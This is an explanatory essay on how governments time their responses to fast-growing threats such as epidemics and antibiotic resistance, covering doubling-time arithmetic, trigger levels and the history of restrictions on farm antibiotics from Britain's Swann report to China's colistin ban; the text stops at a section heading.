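# How institutions have timed their responses to fast-growing threats, from antibiotic resistance to frontier AI

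## Why delay is costly when a threat keeps doubling

Governments, central banks and international bodies sometimes have to decide how to respond to a danger that is still small but growing quickly. They have faced this decision with antibiotic resistance, the thinning of the ozone layer, epidemics and bank runs, and since about 2023 with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials who act early have little evidence to go on and may impose heavy burdens unnecessarily. Waiting gives them better evidence, but the threat grows in the meantime, and lighter measures may stop being enough. How much harm the delay does depends mostly on how long the threat takes to double and how long the institution takes to respond.

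### The arithmetic of delay

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double at its current rate. If the doubling time T stays fixed, the quantity grows exponentially, from N₀ to N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Microbial Primer* that exponential growth need not be fast; the doubling time only has to stay the same as the quantity grows. In their example, one drop of water is in an otherwise empty Olympic swimming pool, and the number of drops doubles every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes. At five minutes it is about 1.5% full, and ten seconds before it overflows it is only half full.

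News reports often give growth as a percentage instead of a doubling time. If g is the growth per day, the doubling time in days is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so growth of 26% a day means doubling every three days, and 9% a day means doubling every eight.

If an institution could act today but waits d days, a threat that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) in the meantime. With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies the threat about fivefold and a fortnight's delay about 25-fold. The factor doesn't depend on the threat's initial size, so a week's delay turns 20 cases into about 100 and 20,000 into about 100,000, although the growth feels less serious to people watching the smaller count.

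A doubling time of three days is realistic for a fast epidemic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, fitted growth curves to the early outbreaks in European countries and found that confirmed cases doubled every three days on average before strong restrictions, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. Admissions to Italian hospitals and intensive care units, which depend much less than case counts on how many people are tested, grew about as fast.

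### Response lag and the level at which to act

The response lag is the time from a change in the threat to the effect of a response. It consists of detection, decision and delivery. Even the part of the lag that no politician controls can be long. Pellis and colleagues estimated that a new restriction took at least nine days to visibly change the case count, because infected people took about that long to fall ill and reach a hospital. In both Italy and the UK, daily cases kept growing at their old rate for about nine days after the first national measure. When cases double every three days, they rise eightfold in that time.

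An institution can allow for this with a trigger, which is a condition that it fixes in advance and whose occurrence should start a stated response. Call the highest tolerable level of the threat K and the response lag L. If the latest reading is X when the institution reacts, the threat will stand at X × 2^(L/T) by the time the response works. To keep that figure at or below K, the trigger must sit no higher than

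X = K × 2^(−L/T).

Suppose a region has 10,000 hospital beds, and the number of hospital patients with a new disease doubles every three days. A count takes three days to reach ministers, they need six days to decide on and announce a restriction, and the number of patients keeps climbing for twelve more days. The total lag is 21 days, or seven doublings. To stay within capacity, ministers therefore have to act on a count of 78 patients, which is 1/128 of capacity, or just under 0.8%.

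Doubling the number of hospital beds gains only one doubling time, which Pellis and colleagues noted was three days for COVID-19, and shortening the lag by three days gains just as much. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated a government that tightened or loosened restrictions according to case counts, which came either from hospital tests with a 14-day delay or from rapid public tests with a two-day delay. The faster counts cut total cases by 80% and the average strictness of restrictions by 6.7%. This result comes from one model with one set of parameters, but it goes against the common assumption that fewer infections must mean more restriction.

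One serious limitation of the formula is that it assumes the response stops growth completely once it takes effect. If a measure only lengthens the doubling time from three days to eight, the threat keeps growing and will still pass K, but later.

Growth also slows without intervention. An epidemic, for example, runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all real cases of exponential growth hit a ceiling, so a logistic (S-shaped) curve may fit the long run better. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value, so the slowdown gives almost no extra time to an institution whose trigger for action is far below the ceiling. But the ceiling may lie below the tolerable level. Following the formula would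 then mean acting against a threat that would have levelled off harmlessly, and early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

People also change their behaviour in response to a threat, which can slow its growth or speed it up. Someone who hears of an outbreak may stay at home before anyone orders them to, which lengthens the doubling time. Depositors who hear of a run on their bank tend to join it.

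The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows T exactly, and T sits in an exponent. In the example above, the two ends of the European range, 2.2 and 4.3 days, give triggers of about 0.13% and 3.4% of hospital capacity. A twofold uncertainty about the doubling time therefore becomes a 25-fold uncertainty about the level at which to act. In March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers were working with a doubling time of five to six days, close to early estimates from China. With a lag of 21 days, that would put the trigger at 5% to 9% of capacity. If the true doubling time was three days, patients would outnumber beds by between seven and eleven to one before the response worked. King and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a few early "superspreading" events, where one person infects many others, make an outbreak look faster than it is.

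### False alarms, late responses and the value of waiting

With the doubling time this uncertain, an institution can either raise a false alarm or respond too late. A false alarm is a costly response to a threat that does not materialise or proves much milder than officials feared. A late response begins after the threat has grown too large for cheaper or milder measures to control. Lowering the trigger for action produces more false alarms and fewer late responses, and raising it does the reverse.

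A simple rule for deciding whether to act compares average costs. Let C be the cost of acting, B the loss that acting would avert if the threat is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs pB on average, so acting has the lower average cost when p is greater than C/B. If a restriction costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $20 billion, the threshold is 5%. An institution that acts on threats with a probability just over 5% will raise a false alarm about nineteen times out of twenty, even though it was right to act every time. Officials who have to defend repeated false alarms to a parliament will find this result uncomfortable. The rule is also hard to apply, because its user must estimate p and express lives, money and liberty in the same units.

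Exponential growth changes the ratio of C to B as time passes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on the experience of pandemics to argue that when a risk spreads exponentially, the costs of postponing action often multiply, while the costs of acting early often merely add up. Four weeks of unnecessary restrictions cost roughly twice as much as two weeks, but if a threat doubles every three days, it grows about 650-fold in four weeks, compared with 25-fold in two. They infer that regulators may have to act on incomplete information, because complete information tends to arrive when intervention costs more or no longer works. Closing a border, for example, does little once the disease is widespread inside it. B then shrinks, so the case for a given measure can weaken just as the evidence for the threat becomes overwhelming. This argument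 is based on the shape of the curve, not on measured costs, and it depends on knowing that the risk is exponential, which is often disputed.

Economists have a well-developed argument for waiting. It goes back to two separate papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by Claude Henry. Both dealt with irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD credits them with the idea of quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

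Suppose a dam in a wild valley would be worth $100 million. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, and a survey will show which within a year. The valley's average value is $90 million, so a planner who ignores the survey builds the dam. Waiting a year to build would cost $10 million in lost electricity. A planner who waits can build the dam if the survey finds the low value, gaining $90 million, or keep the valley if it finds the high one, gaining $160 million. Waiting is therefore worth $125 million on average, against $100 million for building at once. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) stated the principle in a form that applies to other fields: an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained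 by waiting.

This argument favours whichever course keeps options open, although officials and lobbyists can use it as a general licence to wait and see. If a government restricts a pollutant and later learns that it was harmless, factories can start making it again, but if the government holds off and the damage turns out to be permanent, a later restriction cannot undo it. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early. Some responses are irreversible too. A company cannot recover the money it spent on replacing a plant, and children do not get back a lost year of school. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) adds that the value of waiting also depends on being able to postpone the decision. When a threat keeps doubling, postponement does more and more harm. The original result is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing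 choices or for benefits that rise in a straight line, and it does not always hold where an institution can act by degrees.

The trigger formula helps decision-makers estimate how long they can safely wait. In the hospital example, suppose patients occupy only 10 of the 10,000 beds. The trigger level of 78 is then about three doublings away, so ministers have roughly nine days to learn more without losing control of the outcome. It is therefore worth waiting for a study that will report in a week, but not for one that will take a month, however good it is.

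### How people misjudge exponential growth

Officials can use those nine days well only if they realise how little time they have, and people are bad at this kind of judgement. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants five successive values of an exponential series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate a later value. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

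In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a 1978 follow-up, Wagenaar and Timmers reported that participants continued the series by a constant factor, but one that was much too small. People's estimates typically reflected less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone making this error would treat a series that nearly triples at every step as if it grew by about 20% each time. Five steps after 148, they would estimate about 400, when the right answer is about 22,000.

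In the follow-up, Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether more data would help by giving 128 psychology students in Leiden the same curves, drawn from three, five or seven points, with 20 seconds for each problem. More points made the estimates worse. Students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as the answers of those who saw three, apparently because the steps between neighbouring numbers looked smaller. If the same holds outside the classroom, a daily bulletin could leave its readers less alarmed than a weekly one.

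Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, re-examined a seminal study in this literature and judged it seriously flawed, although researchers were citing it more and more. But the evidence for the bias does not depend on any single experiment, and the pandemic let psychologists look for it in people who had strong reasons to pay attention.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the third study, participants saw the current number of cases, read that it was doubling every three days, and estimated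 the number about two weeks ahead. Half estimated the final figure directly. The other half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher. This second group also expressed more support for distancing and lockdowns, but that effect was statistically modest (p = 0.024), and what people said may differ from what they later did.

The wording of the question matters as well. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students in Switzerland about a country with 974 infections that would reach about a million in 30 days. Students who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000. Those who read that cases doubled every three days, an equivalent rate, gave a median of 256,000. When asked instead how long it would take to reach a million, students gave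 the correct median answer of 30 days. Wording had a similar effect on estimates of what a restriction would achieve. By slowing growth, the restriction would have avoided about 985,000 infections, but students who saw growth rates gave a median estimate of 8,600. Students who saw doubling times and were asked how much time the country would gain gave the correct median answer of 50 days.

Charts can also help, though less dependably. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked them to estimate day 30. A logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line, brought estimates close to the truth for the slowest of five outbreaks, but they were still too low for the faster ones. For the two slowest outbreaks, estimates were more accurate with the logarithmic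 chart than with a linear one, whatever the range of the axis. For the three fastest, they were clearly more accurate only when the linear chart's axis was stretched to fit a much larger epidemic.

Findings about students and online volunteers may not hold for health ministers, so it would be rash to blame every late response on intuition. The British advisers of March 2020 understood exponential growth but had the wrong doubling time. Correcting it took better data rather than better charts, and Pellis and colleagues report that the advisers quickly revised their estimate once two separate analyses pointed to three days.

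### Signals, triggers and precommitments

An institution that distrusts its judgement in the moment can make some decisions in advance. An early-warning signal is an observation that indicates growing danger before most of the harm has occurred, such as a rise in hospital admissions from 10 to 20 in three days, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. A trigger specifies the response to a given condition, for instance that venues should close when patients fill 78 beds. A precommitment is a promise, rule or law that binds an institution to a response before the event. Ministers can delay a closure that is only in a planning document, but they have to change the law to avoid one required by statute.

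In the hospital example, ministers spent six days of the 21-day lag deciding. If a binding precommitment removed those six days, the lag would fall to 15 days and the trigger could rise from 1/128 of capacity to 1/32, or from 78 patients to about 310. The ministers could then wait for four times as many cases, and so for better evidence, while giving the same protection. Precommitments can therefore reduce false alarms, in addition to the usual argument that they cure weak political will.

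Detailed rules reduce flexibility. Kolt and colleagues argue that rules which try to foresee every contingency have inherent limits in complex systems, and that open-ended standards, which leave regulators to judge what evidence is enough, may work better on balance. Judgement takes time, though, and the time available varies greatly between threats.

### How fast the threats grew

| Threat | What grows | Rough doubling time | Exponential? |
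|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | Money withdrawn | Hours to a day | No, withdrawals come in jumps |
| Epidemic (COVID-19, Europe, early 2020) | Confirmed cases | About 3 days | Nearly, for a few weeks |
| CFC production | Yearly output | Five or six years in the 1950s and 1960s | Roughly, until the mid-1970s |
| Antibiotic resistance | Share of infections that resist a drug | Months to decades, by drug and microbe | Only while the share is small |

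Only the epidemic figure comes from a careful fit to data, and the others are order-of-magnitude estimates. Of the four, bank runs fit exponential growth least well, because depositors all react to the same news and the run ends when the bank closes or the money is gone.

Production of CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy ozone) climbed at a fairly steady rate for two decades. But the damage depends on how much has built up in the air, where the gases last for decades, so the harm continues long after the factories stop. This makes the delivery part of the response lag very long. Inputs to AI have grown faster than CFC output did. The computing power used to train models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to figures that Kolt and colleagues cite, which means it doubled every five or six months.

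The ratio of resistant to susceptible microbes can keep doubling, even though the resistant share cannot pass 100%. King and colleagues give the example of two strains of a pathogen, one infecting 1.2 new people per case and the other 1.1. The ratio between them doubles about every eight rounds of infection. One doubling takes the fitter strain from 1% of cases to 2%, and a much later one takes it from 50% to 67%. A hospital that watches only the percentage will see little change for a long time, and then see the drug fail within a few doublings.

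## Antibiotic resistance from 1945 to 2026, with early warnings and late restrictions

Scientists knew that bacteria could resist penicillin before most doctors had ever used it. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain found a strain of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, that made an enzyme that destroyed the drug. Two years later Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon of Boston University described resistant staphylococci, which cause many wound infections, in hospital patients. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) describes even earlier resistance to the sulfonamides, the synthetic drugs that preceded penicillin. Doctors in Baltimore saw gonorrhoea resist them in 1937. By 1944 sulfonamides failed in more than 30% of gonorrhoea cases, and by the late 1940s over 90% of laboratory samples of the bacterium were resistant.

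Early-warning signals were therefore available from the start. Most of the delay that followed came from the decision part of the response lag.

### How resistance grows and spreads

In any large population of bacteria, a few cells may carry a mutation or a gene that protects them from a given drug. The drug kills their competitors and leaves them room to multiply. If one cell in a million is resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.9% of the susceptible cells and none of the resistant ones, the survivors include one resistant cell for every thousand susceptible ones. If both kinds then regrow at the same speed, a second course leaves them in equal numbers. A low dose in animal feed gives resistant cells a smaller advantage, but every day and in whole herds.

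Until the 1960s most experts assumed that bacteria passed resistance only to their descendants. Kirchhelle (2018), in *Swann Song*, a history of British policy on farm antibiotics, considers this assumption the decisive reason officials were so relaxed. If it were true, resistance on a farm would be a local problem and would fade once the farmer stopped using the drug, because ordinary bacteria would outgrow the resistant ones.

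Researchers in Japan then realised that bacteria also pass resistance genes to other strains and even other species. The genes often sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome, which one cell can copy into another on contact. In 1965 the British bacteriologists E. S. Anderson and Naomi Datta described the transfer of resistance to previously sensitive *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. One plasmid that Anderson's laboratory studied made almost every recipient cell resistant after a night's contact.

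One plasmid can carry genes for resistance to several drugs, so using any one of them favours resistance to all of them. Anderson wrote that other resistances would flourish "under the umbrella of tetracycline", a drug farmers were feeding to pigs and chickens by the ton. Withdrawing one drug may therefore achieve little while farmers keep using another. A harmless bacterium in a pig can also pass its resistance genes to a dangerous one in a person. Anderson told a government committee that the change might be irreversible, which would weaken the usual case for waiting.

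### Fleming's warning and Barber's hospital

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance twice in 1945. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* quotes him in the *New York Times* that June, saying a "thoughtless person playing with penicillin" would be morally responsible for a later patient's death. In his Nobel lecture that December, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough," and illustrated this with an imagined Mr X who buys the drug for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving streptococci become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works.

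Fleming correctly predicted resistance but misjudged who would cause it. He worried about ignorant people dosing themselves, and Britain quickly addressed that risk with a 1947 act that made penicillin available only on prescription. Meanwhile, resistance was spreading in hospitals, where doctors controlled every dose.

The bacteriologist Mary Barber measured penicillin resistance in staphylococci at Hammersmith Hospital in London. She found very few resistant strains from before 1944. According to Orsini and colleagues, resistant strains then rose from 12.5% to 38% of her samples between April 1946 and June 1947, and reached 59% in 1948. In the first of these increases, the ratio of resistant to susceptible strains rose from one in seven to about three in five, doubling about every seven months if growth was steady. *A Comprehensive Review of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in the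 Aquaculture Sector* gives 14% for 1946 and the same 38% for 1947, which barely changes the doubling time.

Barber called the rise alarming and blamed the spread of a few resistant strains from patient to patient. At her next hospital she found that nurses carried such strains in their noses soon after starting work on the wards. She argued for less penicillin and stricter hygiene, and the policies she tried at Hammersmith from 1958 controlled the problem well there. They were hard to copy because they demanded extra work from everyone, including porters and cleaners, even when nobody on the ward was obviously in danger.

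Some of her colleagues also doubted that restraint would be enough. *Hospital Cross-Infection*, a paper from the late 1950s, reported penicillin resistance in over 80% of staphylococci from in-patients and nurses. It called the idea that more sensible prescribing would solve the problem an over-simplification, and expressed hope that chemists would alter the penicillin molecule so that the bacterial enzyme could no longer destroy it. Chemists soon did so with methicillin, but in 1961 British bacteriologists found staphylococci resistant to that too. New drugs like methicillin gave doctors relief for about three decades and made the earlier warnings seem exaggerated. Participants at a 1959 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on resistance could not agree on a definition of the word.

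### Britain restricts feed and leaves prescriptions alone

By then Britain had loosened its 1947 law. American researchers had found in 1949 that small, regular doses of antibiotics made animals grow faster on less feed. Britain was short of meat and foreign currency, and in 1953 Parliament allowed farmers to buy feed containing penicillin and a tetracycline without a prescription. Health officials objected that this would defeat the purpose of the 1947 law. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist advising the government, replied that doctors and vets could turn to other antibiotics if penicillin failed. The minister of agriculture privately called the change a medical experiment, but officials had no laboratories that could monitor the results. Sales of medicated feed rose from about 69,000 tons in 1954 to 446,000 in 1959, doubling in less than two years on average.

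Evidence of harm to people took longer to appear. In 1960 the veterinary researcher Herbert Williams Smith reported resistant staphylococci in 67% of pigs on tetracycline feed, and found that farm workers carried largely the same strains as their animals. The government had just set up a committee under Lord Netherthorpe, a former president of the farmers' union. Braude, now a member, asked Williams Smith for conclusive evidence that resistant farm bacteria had hurt anyone, and he had none. The bacteriologist James Howie then told the committee it could ban antibiotics in feed, allow them all, or leave things as they were. The committee chose the last, except that new antibiotics could go into feed only if they had no use in medicine.

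Anderson's laboratory, which identified *Salmonella* strains from across the country, soon had evidence against the assumption behind this compromise, that resistance stayed where it arose. One strain, Type 29, made up 9 of the 882 cultures of its species that the laboratory examined in the winter of 1961–62. Three winters later it made up 800 of 2,109, and 784 of those 800 were resistant to at least one drug. Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to a single dealer in Sussex, who sold week-old calves with six-week feeding kits containing antibiotics. This was legal, so officials could not stop him.

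The committee reconvened twice, and in January 1967 it recommended a new inquiry into veterinary use. The Agricultural Research Council blocked publication for months, and ministries argued over whether the inquiry should also cover human medicine. In late 1967 a resistant *E. coli* strain killed fifteen infants in hospitals around Middlesbrough. After a BBC programme linked the deaths to farm antibiotics, officials hurriedly arranged the meeting they had been postponing. Michael Swann's committee started work in July 1968, and another thirty babies died in Manchester before it finished. The link to farming was weaker than the public believed. Anderson thought the Middlesbrough strains could have come from people or from animals, and poor hospital hygiene had helped spread them. The deaths that finally moved the government may therefore have had little to do with the practice it later restricted.

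Swann's report of November 1969 recommended action without waiting for proof of the size of the danger. It divided antibiotics into "feed" drugs, which farmers could buy without a prescription because doctors had little use for them, and "therapeutic" drugs, which would need one. Penicillin and the tetracyclines were classed as therapeutic, and a ban on using them as growth promoters took effect in 1971. The agriculture minister told MPs, "We are acting in advance of any injurious effect of antibiotics" (Hansard, 1969), although Swann's committee had concluded that farm use had already harmed human health.

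The minister also assured MPs that the reform would not limit vets' prescriptions, and this became its main weakness. A farmer who could no longer buy low-dose penicillin feed could ask a vet for a higher dose of the same drug, and vets earned a 50% markup on what they sold. Swann's committee had found little excuse for treating uninfected animals, but it left the matter to professional judgement. Kirchhelle puts antibiotic use in British animals at about 168 tons in 1967 and, even after recent cuts, 337 tons in 2016. A committee of MPs noted in UK Parliament's *Ministers must stop unnecessary use of antibiotics in healthcare and farming* that veterinary use of tetracyclines had grown nearly tenfold since Swann, and of penicillins nearly fivefold.

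Officials might have noticed the failure sooner if they had measured it. The body meant to oversee antibiotics received neither money nor powers and closed in the early 1980s. Experts had called for routine monitoring of resistant *E. coli* since the 1960s, but budget cuts hindered this. Meanwhile, Britain promoted the policy abroad, and the European Economic Community adopted nearly identical rules in 1970.

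### The United States waits forty years

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved antibiotics for growth promotion in 1951. Swann's report led it to set up a task force, and in 1973 it issued a rule saying it would propose to revoke approval for low doses in feed unless manufacturers supplied data that settled the safety questions. The data did not satisfy the agency, so in 1977 it proposed to end all use of penicillin in feed and most low-dose use of tetracyclines, and offered the manufacturers a hearing.

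Congress stepped in before any hearing took place. In 1978 a House committee paid for a National Academy of Sciences study and hinted that FDA should wait for it. The Academy reported in 1980 that existing data could neither prove nor disprove a danger to people, and that the research needed to measure the risk "may not be possible". A Senate committee nevertheless told FDA in 1981 to keep its proposals on hold until further studies were complete. Two of those studies, in the 1980s, found that resistant bacteria probably did travel from farm animals to people and that there was considerable indirect evidence of a hazard, but FDA never held the hearings.

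In December 2011 the FDA dropped its 1977 proposals. Its *Withdrawal of Notices of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2011) explains that they were out of date and that formally withdrawing a drug takes too long. Withdrawing the nitrofurans, a class of animal drugs, had taken nearly 20 years. Withdrawing enrofloxacin, a poultry drug, had taken almost five years and cost the agency about $3.3 million. The FDA preferred to work with the manufacturers.

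Five campaign groups had already sued FDA under a law that provides that the agency "shall" withdraw approval if it "finds" that new evidence leaves a drug not shown to be safe. A lower court agreed that the 1977 notices contained such a finding, so FDA had to act. In *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014), the Second Circuit disagreed by two to one. The majority ruled that FDA must withdraw a drug only if it makes the finding after a hearing, and that it could choose not to hold one. Katzmann (2014), the dissenting judge, pointed out that the agency had never abandoned its 1977 view. The law had looked like a precommitment, but the ruling let FDA decide whether the condition for withdrawal was ever met.

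In 2013 FDA asked manufacturers to voluntarily remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics, meaning those that also matter in human medicine, and they all agreed. Since January 2017 farmers have not been able to use these drugs legally for growth, and have needed a vet's authorisation to put them in feed or water. The vet must first evaluate the animals, according to CDFA, California's agriculture department. Sales fell by about a third in 2017 and then stayed fairly flat. In 2023 they were 37% below their 2015 peak (FDA, 2024).

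This was a substantial fall, but it came forty years after the original proposal. As in Britain, the rules still let vets authorise the same drugs to prevent disease in healthy herds. FDA reported that sales rose by 16% in 2024, which left them 27% below the peak. It cautions that sales vary with the number and health of animals, and that farmers may not use everything they buy.

### Sweden, Denmark and the European bans

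Sweden banned antibiotic growth promoters without a disaster or a long legal process. According to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*, the farmers' federation adopted a policy of restricted use in 1981 and asked for a total ban on growth promoters in 1984, after a public debate over whether farming should depend on drugs at all. The ban took effect in 1986, when practically all Swedish feed for pigs and broiler chickens contained them. Unlike Swann's reform, it covered every antibiotic used for growth, including those with no role in medicine.

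Pig farmers struggled at first after Sweden's ban. The veterinarian Martin Wierup later reported that piglets took five to six days longer to reach 25 kg and that deaths after weaning rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Vets prescribed large amounts of medicated feed for several years. Farmers then improved housing and hygiene and changed how they weaned piglets, and by 1999 total antibiotic use in Swedish animals was about 55% lower than before the ban.

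Denmark acted on one drug at a time and measured the results. Its farmers used avoparcin, a growth promoter with no medical use, which Swann's scheme would have classed as safe. But avoparcin is chemically similar to vancomycin, which hospitals reserve for infections that resist almost all other drugs. Bacteria that resist one usually resist the other, and *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* cites avoparcin as a standard example of this cross-resistance. In 1994 Danish animals received about 24 tonnes of avoparcin, while Danish patients received about 24 kg of vancomycin. Scientists then found vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a group of gut bacteria, in Danish pigs and chickens, and the government banned avoparcin in May 1995.

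In the same year Denmark set up DANMAP, a programme that tests bacteria from healthy animals, food and patients every year and compares the results with records of drug use. Its data showed that resistance could fall quickly. In 2001 a team led by Frank Aarestrup reported that the resistant share of *Enterococcus faecium* in chickens had dropped from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs the share stayed at about 20% for two years after the ban. The plasmids in the pig bacteria also carried resistance to tylosin, which farmers were still feeding to pigs, and the share fell to 6% only after they cut back on tylosin. Both of Anderson's predictions from the 1960s were partly right, since resistance was reversible but restricting a single drug was not always enough to reverse it.

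Danish producers stopped using all growth promoters by the end of 1999. The industry expected the bans to lead to more sick animals and more treatment, and the amount of antibiotics prescribed did rise, from 48 tonnes in 1996 to 94 in 2001. That was less than half of the 206 tonnes that Danish animals had received in 1994, including growth promoters. An expert panel convened by the WHO put the extra cost at about one euro per pig, or 1% of production costs, and found no net cost for chickens. Denmark had also capped the profit that vets could make from selling drugs, which partly closed the gap that Swann had left.

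The more serious objection was that the bans might not help patients. The United States had never licensed avoparcin, yet its hospitals had a worse problem with vancomycin-resistant enterococci than Europe's, because American doctors used so much vancomycin. Carriage among healthy people did fall after the ban, from 12% in 1994 to about 3% in 1997 in one German region. But hospital infections depend mostly on hospital prescribing and hygiene, as Barber had argued, and no study has shown that any of the feed bans clearly reduced deaths.

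The European Union (EU) banned avoparcin in 1997 and decided in December 1998 to ban four more growth promoters. It ended use of the rest in January 2006.

### Pfizer v Council and the standard of proof

One of the four drugs was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The company sued, and the court had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it may act on a growing risk.

The EU's Council, which represents the member states, banned virginiamycin because it feared that farm use of the drug would undermine related antibiotics that doctors were starting to need against vancomycin-resistant infections. Pfizer had a good argument against the ban. Farmers had used the drug for decades without a documented case of harm to a patient, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed the Danish evidence in 1998 and concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk.

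The EU's Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer in September 2002. It held that authorities may restrict a product before a danger is fully proven or has done its damage, but not because of a purely hypothetical risk or scientifically untested conjecture. The risk must be adequately supported by the scientific data available at the time, even if its reality and extent remain uncertain. In this case the data included resistance in farm animals, known ways for genes to move between bacteria, and an experiment in which bacteria exchanged resistance inside live rats.

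The judges also held that scientists assess how likely the harm is, while politicians decide how much risk is unacceptable. A government may therefore depart from its scientific advisers' advice if it gives reasons based on evidence of at least equal scientific weight. Unlike a simple cost-benefit rule, the ruling set no minimum probability of harm and required only that the estimate have a scientific basis. Congress treated much the same gap in the evidence as a reason for more research, while the European court let regulators act despite it.

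Critics of the ruling worry that "adequately supported" is vague enough to cover almost anything, and that the ruling rewards governments for ignoring inconvenient advice. It also only permits early action, and would not have forced a reluctant government to act.

### Colistin and the discovery of mcr-1

Doctors had largely abandoned colistin, an old antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, but they returned to it as a last resort when some bacteria became resistant to nearly everything else. Meanwhile farmers, especially in China, fed it to animals in large quantities because it was cheap. This seemed tolerable because the only known colistin resistance came from chromosomal mutations, which do not pass easily between bacteria. Officials in the 1950s had made the same assumption about penicillin.

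In November 2015 a team led by Yi-Yun Liu reported a colistin-resistance gene, which they named mcr-1, on a plasmid in *E. coli* from a Chinese pig farm. They found it in *E. coli* from 21% of the animals they sampled at slaughter, 15% of raw meat samples and about 1% of hospital patients with infections. Other laboratories searched their collections and soon found the gene on several continents. Some Chinese chicken samples from the 1980s contained it, so surveillance programmes, which were not looking for it, had missed it for about thirty years.

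China responded quickly to the discovery of mcr-1, a gene that makes bacteria resistant to colistin. In July 2016 it announced that it would end the use of colistin as a growth promoter, and the ban took effect the following spring, less than eighteen months after the discovery. A later study led by Yang Wang compared samples from before and after the ban, and found that colistin-resistant *E. coli* fell from 34% to 5% of samples from pigs and from 18% to 5% of samples from chickens. The share of hospital patients carrying *E. coli* with mcr-1 fell from 14% in 2016 to 6% in 2019.

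These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and they measure carriage of bacteria rather than illness. But the fall in carriage was large, and it followed a drop of about 90% in Chinese colistin production. In 2020 China extended the ban to nearly all growth-promoting antibiotics in feed. Restricting colistin was easier than restricting penicillin had been in the 1970s, because China was protecting a last-resort drug, had a single gene to track, and had farmers who could switch to other antibiotics.

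### The global burden and the 2024 target

Researchers estimate deaths from resistance in two ways. A death is attributable to resistance if the patient would have survived the same kind of infection if it had been susceptible to drugs. It is associated with resistance if a resistant infection contributed to it, whether or not a working drug would have saved the patient. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated 1.27 million attributable and 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019, and 1.14 million and 4.71 million in 2021. Orsini and colleagues cite its forecasts of 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050, each with a wide margin of error. These figures all come from models, because many countries with the heaviest burden have few laboratories.

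Surveillance has improved, with 104 countries supplying data to the WHO's monitoring system in 2023, up from 25 in 2016. In October 2025 the WHO reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. Resistance had grown since 2018 in over 40% of the drug-microbe combinations it tracked, typically by 5% to 15% a year, which means doubling every five to fourteen years. But nearly half of countries supplied no data for 2023, and countries that test only their sickest patients tend to overstate resistance.

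In a September 2024 declaration, United Nations members agreed to cut annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance to about 4.46 million by 2030, 10% below the 2019 figure. Estimated deaths in 2021 were already almost halfway to that target, partly because pandemic restrictions had also reduced other respiratory infections. An early draft of the declaration had called for cutting antibiotic use on farms by at least 30%, but governments replaced this with a promise to reduce it "meaningfully". The declaration is not binding, and countries face no penalty for missing the target.

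The record by late 2026 is mixed. The EU has gone furthest. Since 2022 it has banned routine use of antibiotics in farm animals and allowed preventive treatment only in exceptional cases, which addresses the gap the Swann report left in 1969. American sales of antibiotics for farm animals rose in the same year as the UN declaration. Orsini and colleagues count 13 new antibiotics against priority bacteria since 2017, but add that bacteria are already becoming less susceptible to recent ones.

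### Why there are targets but few triggers

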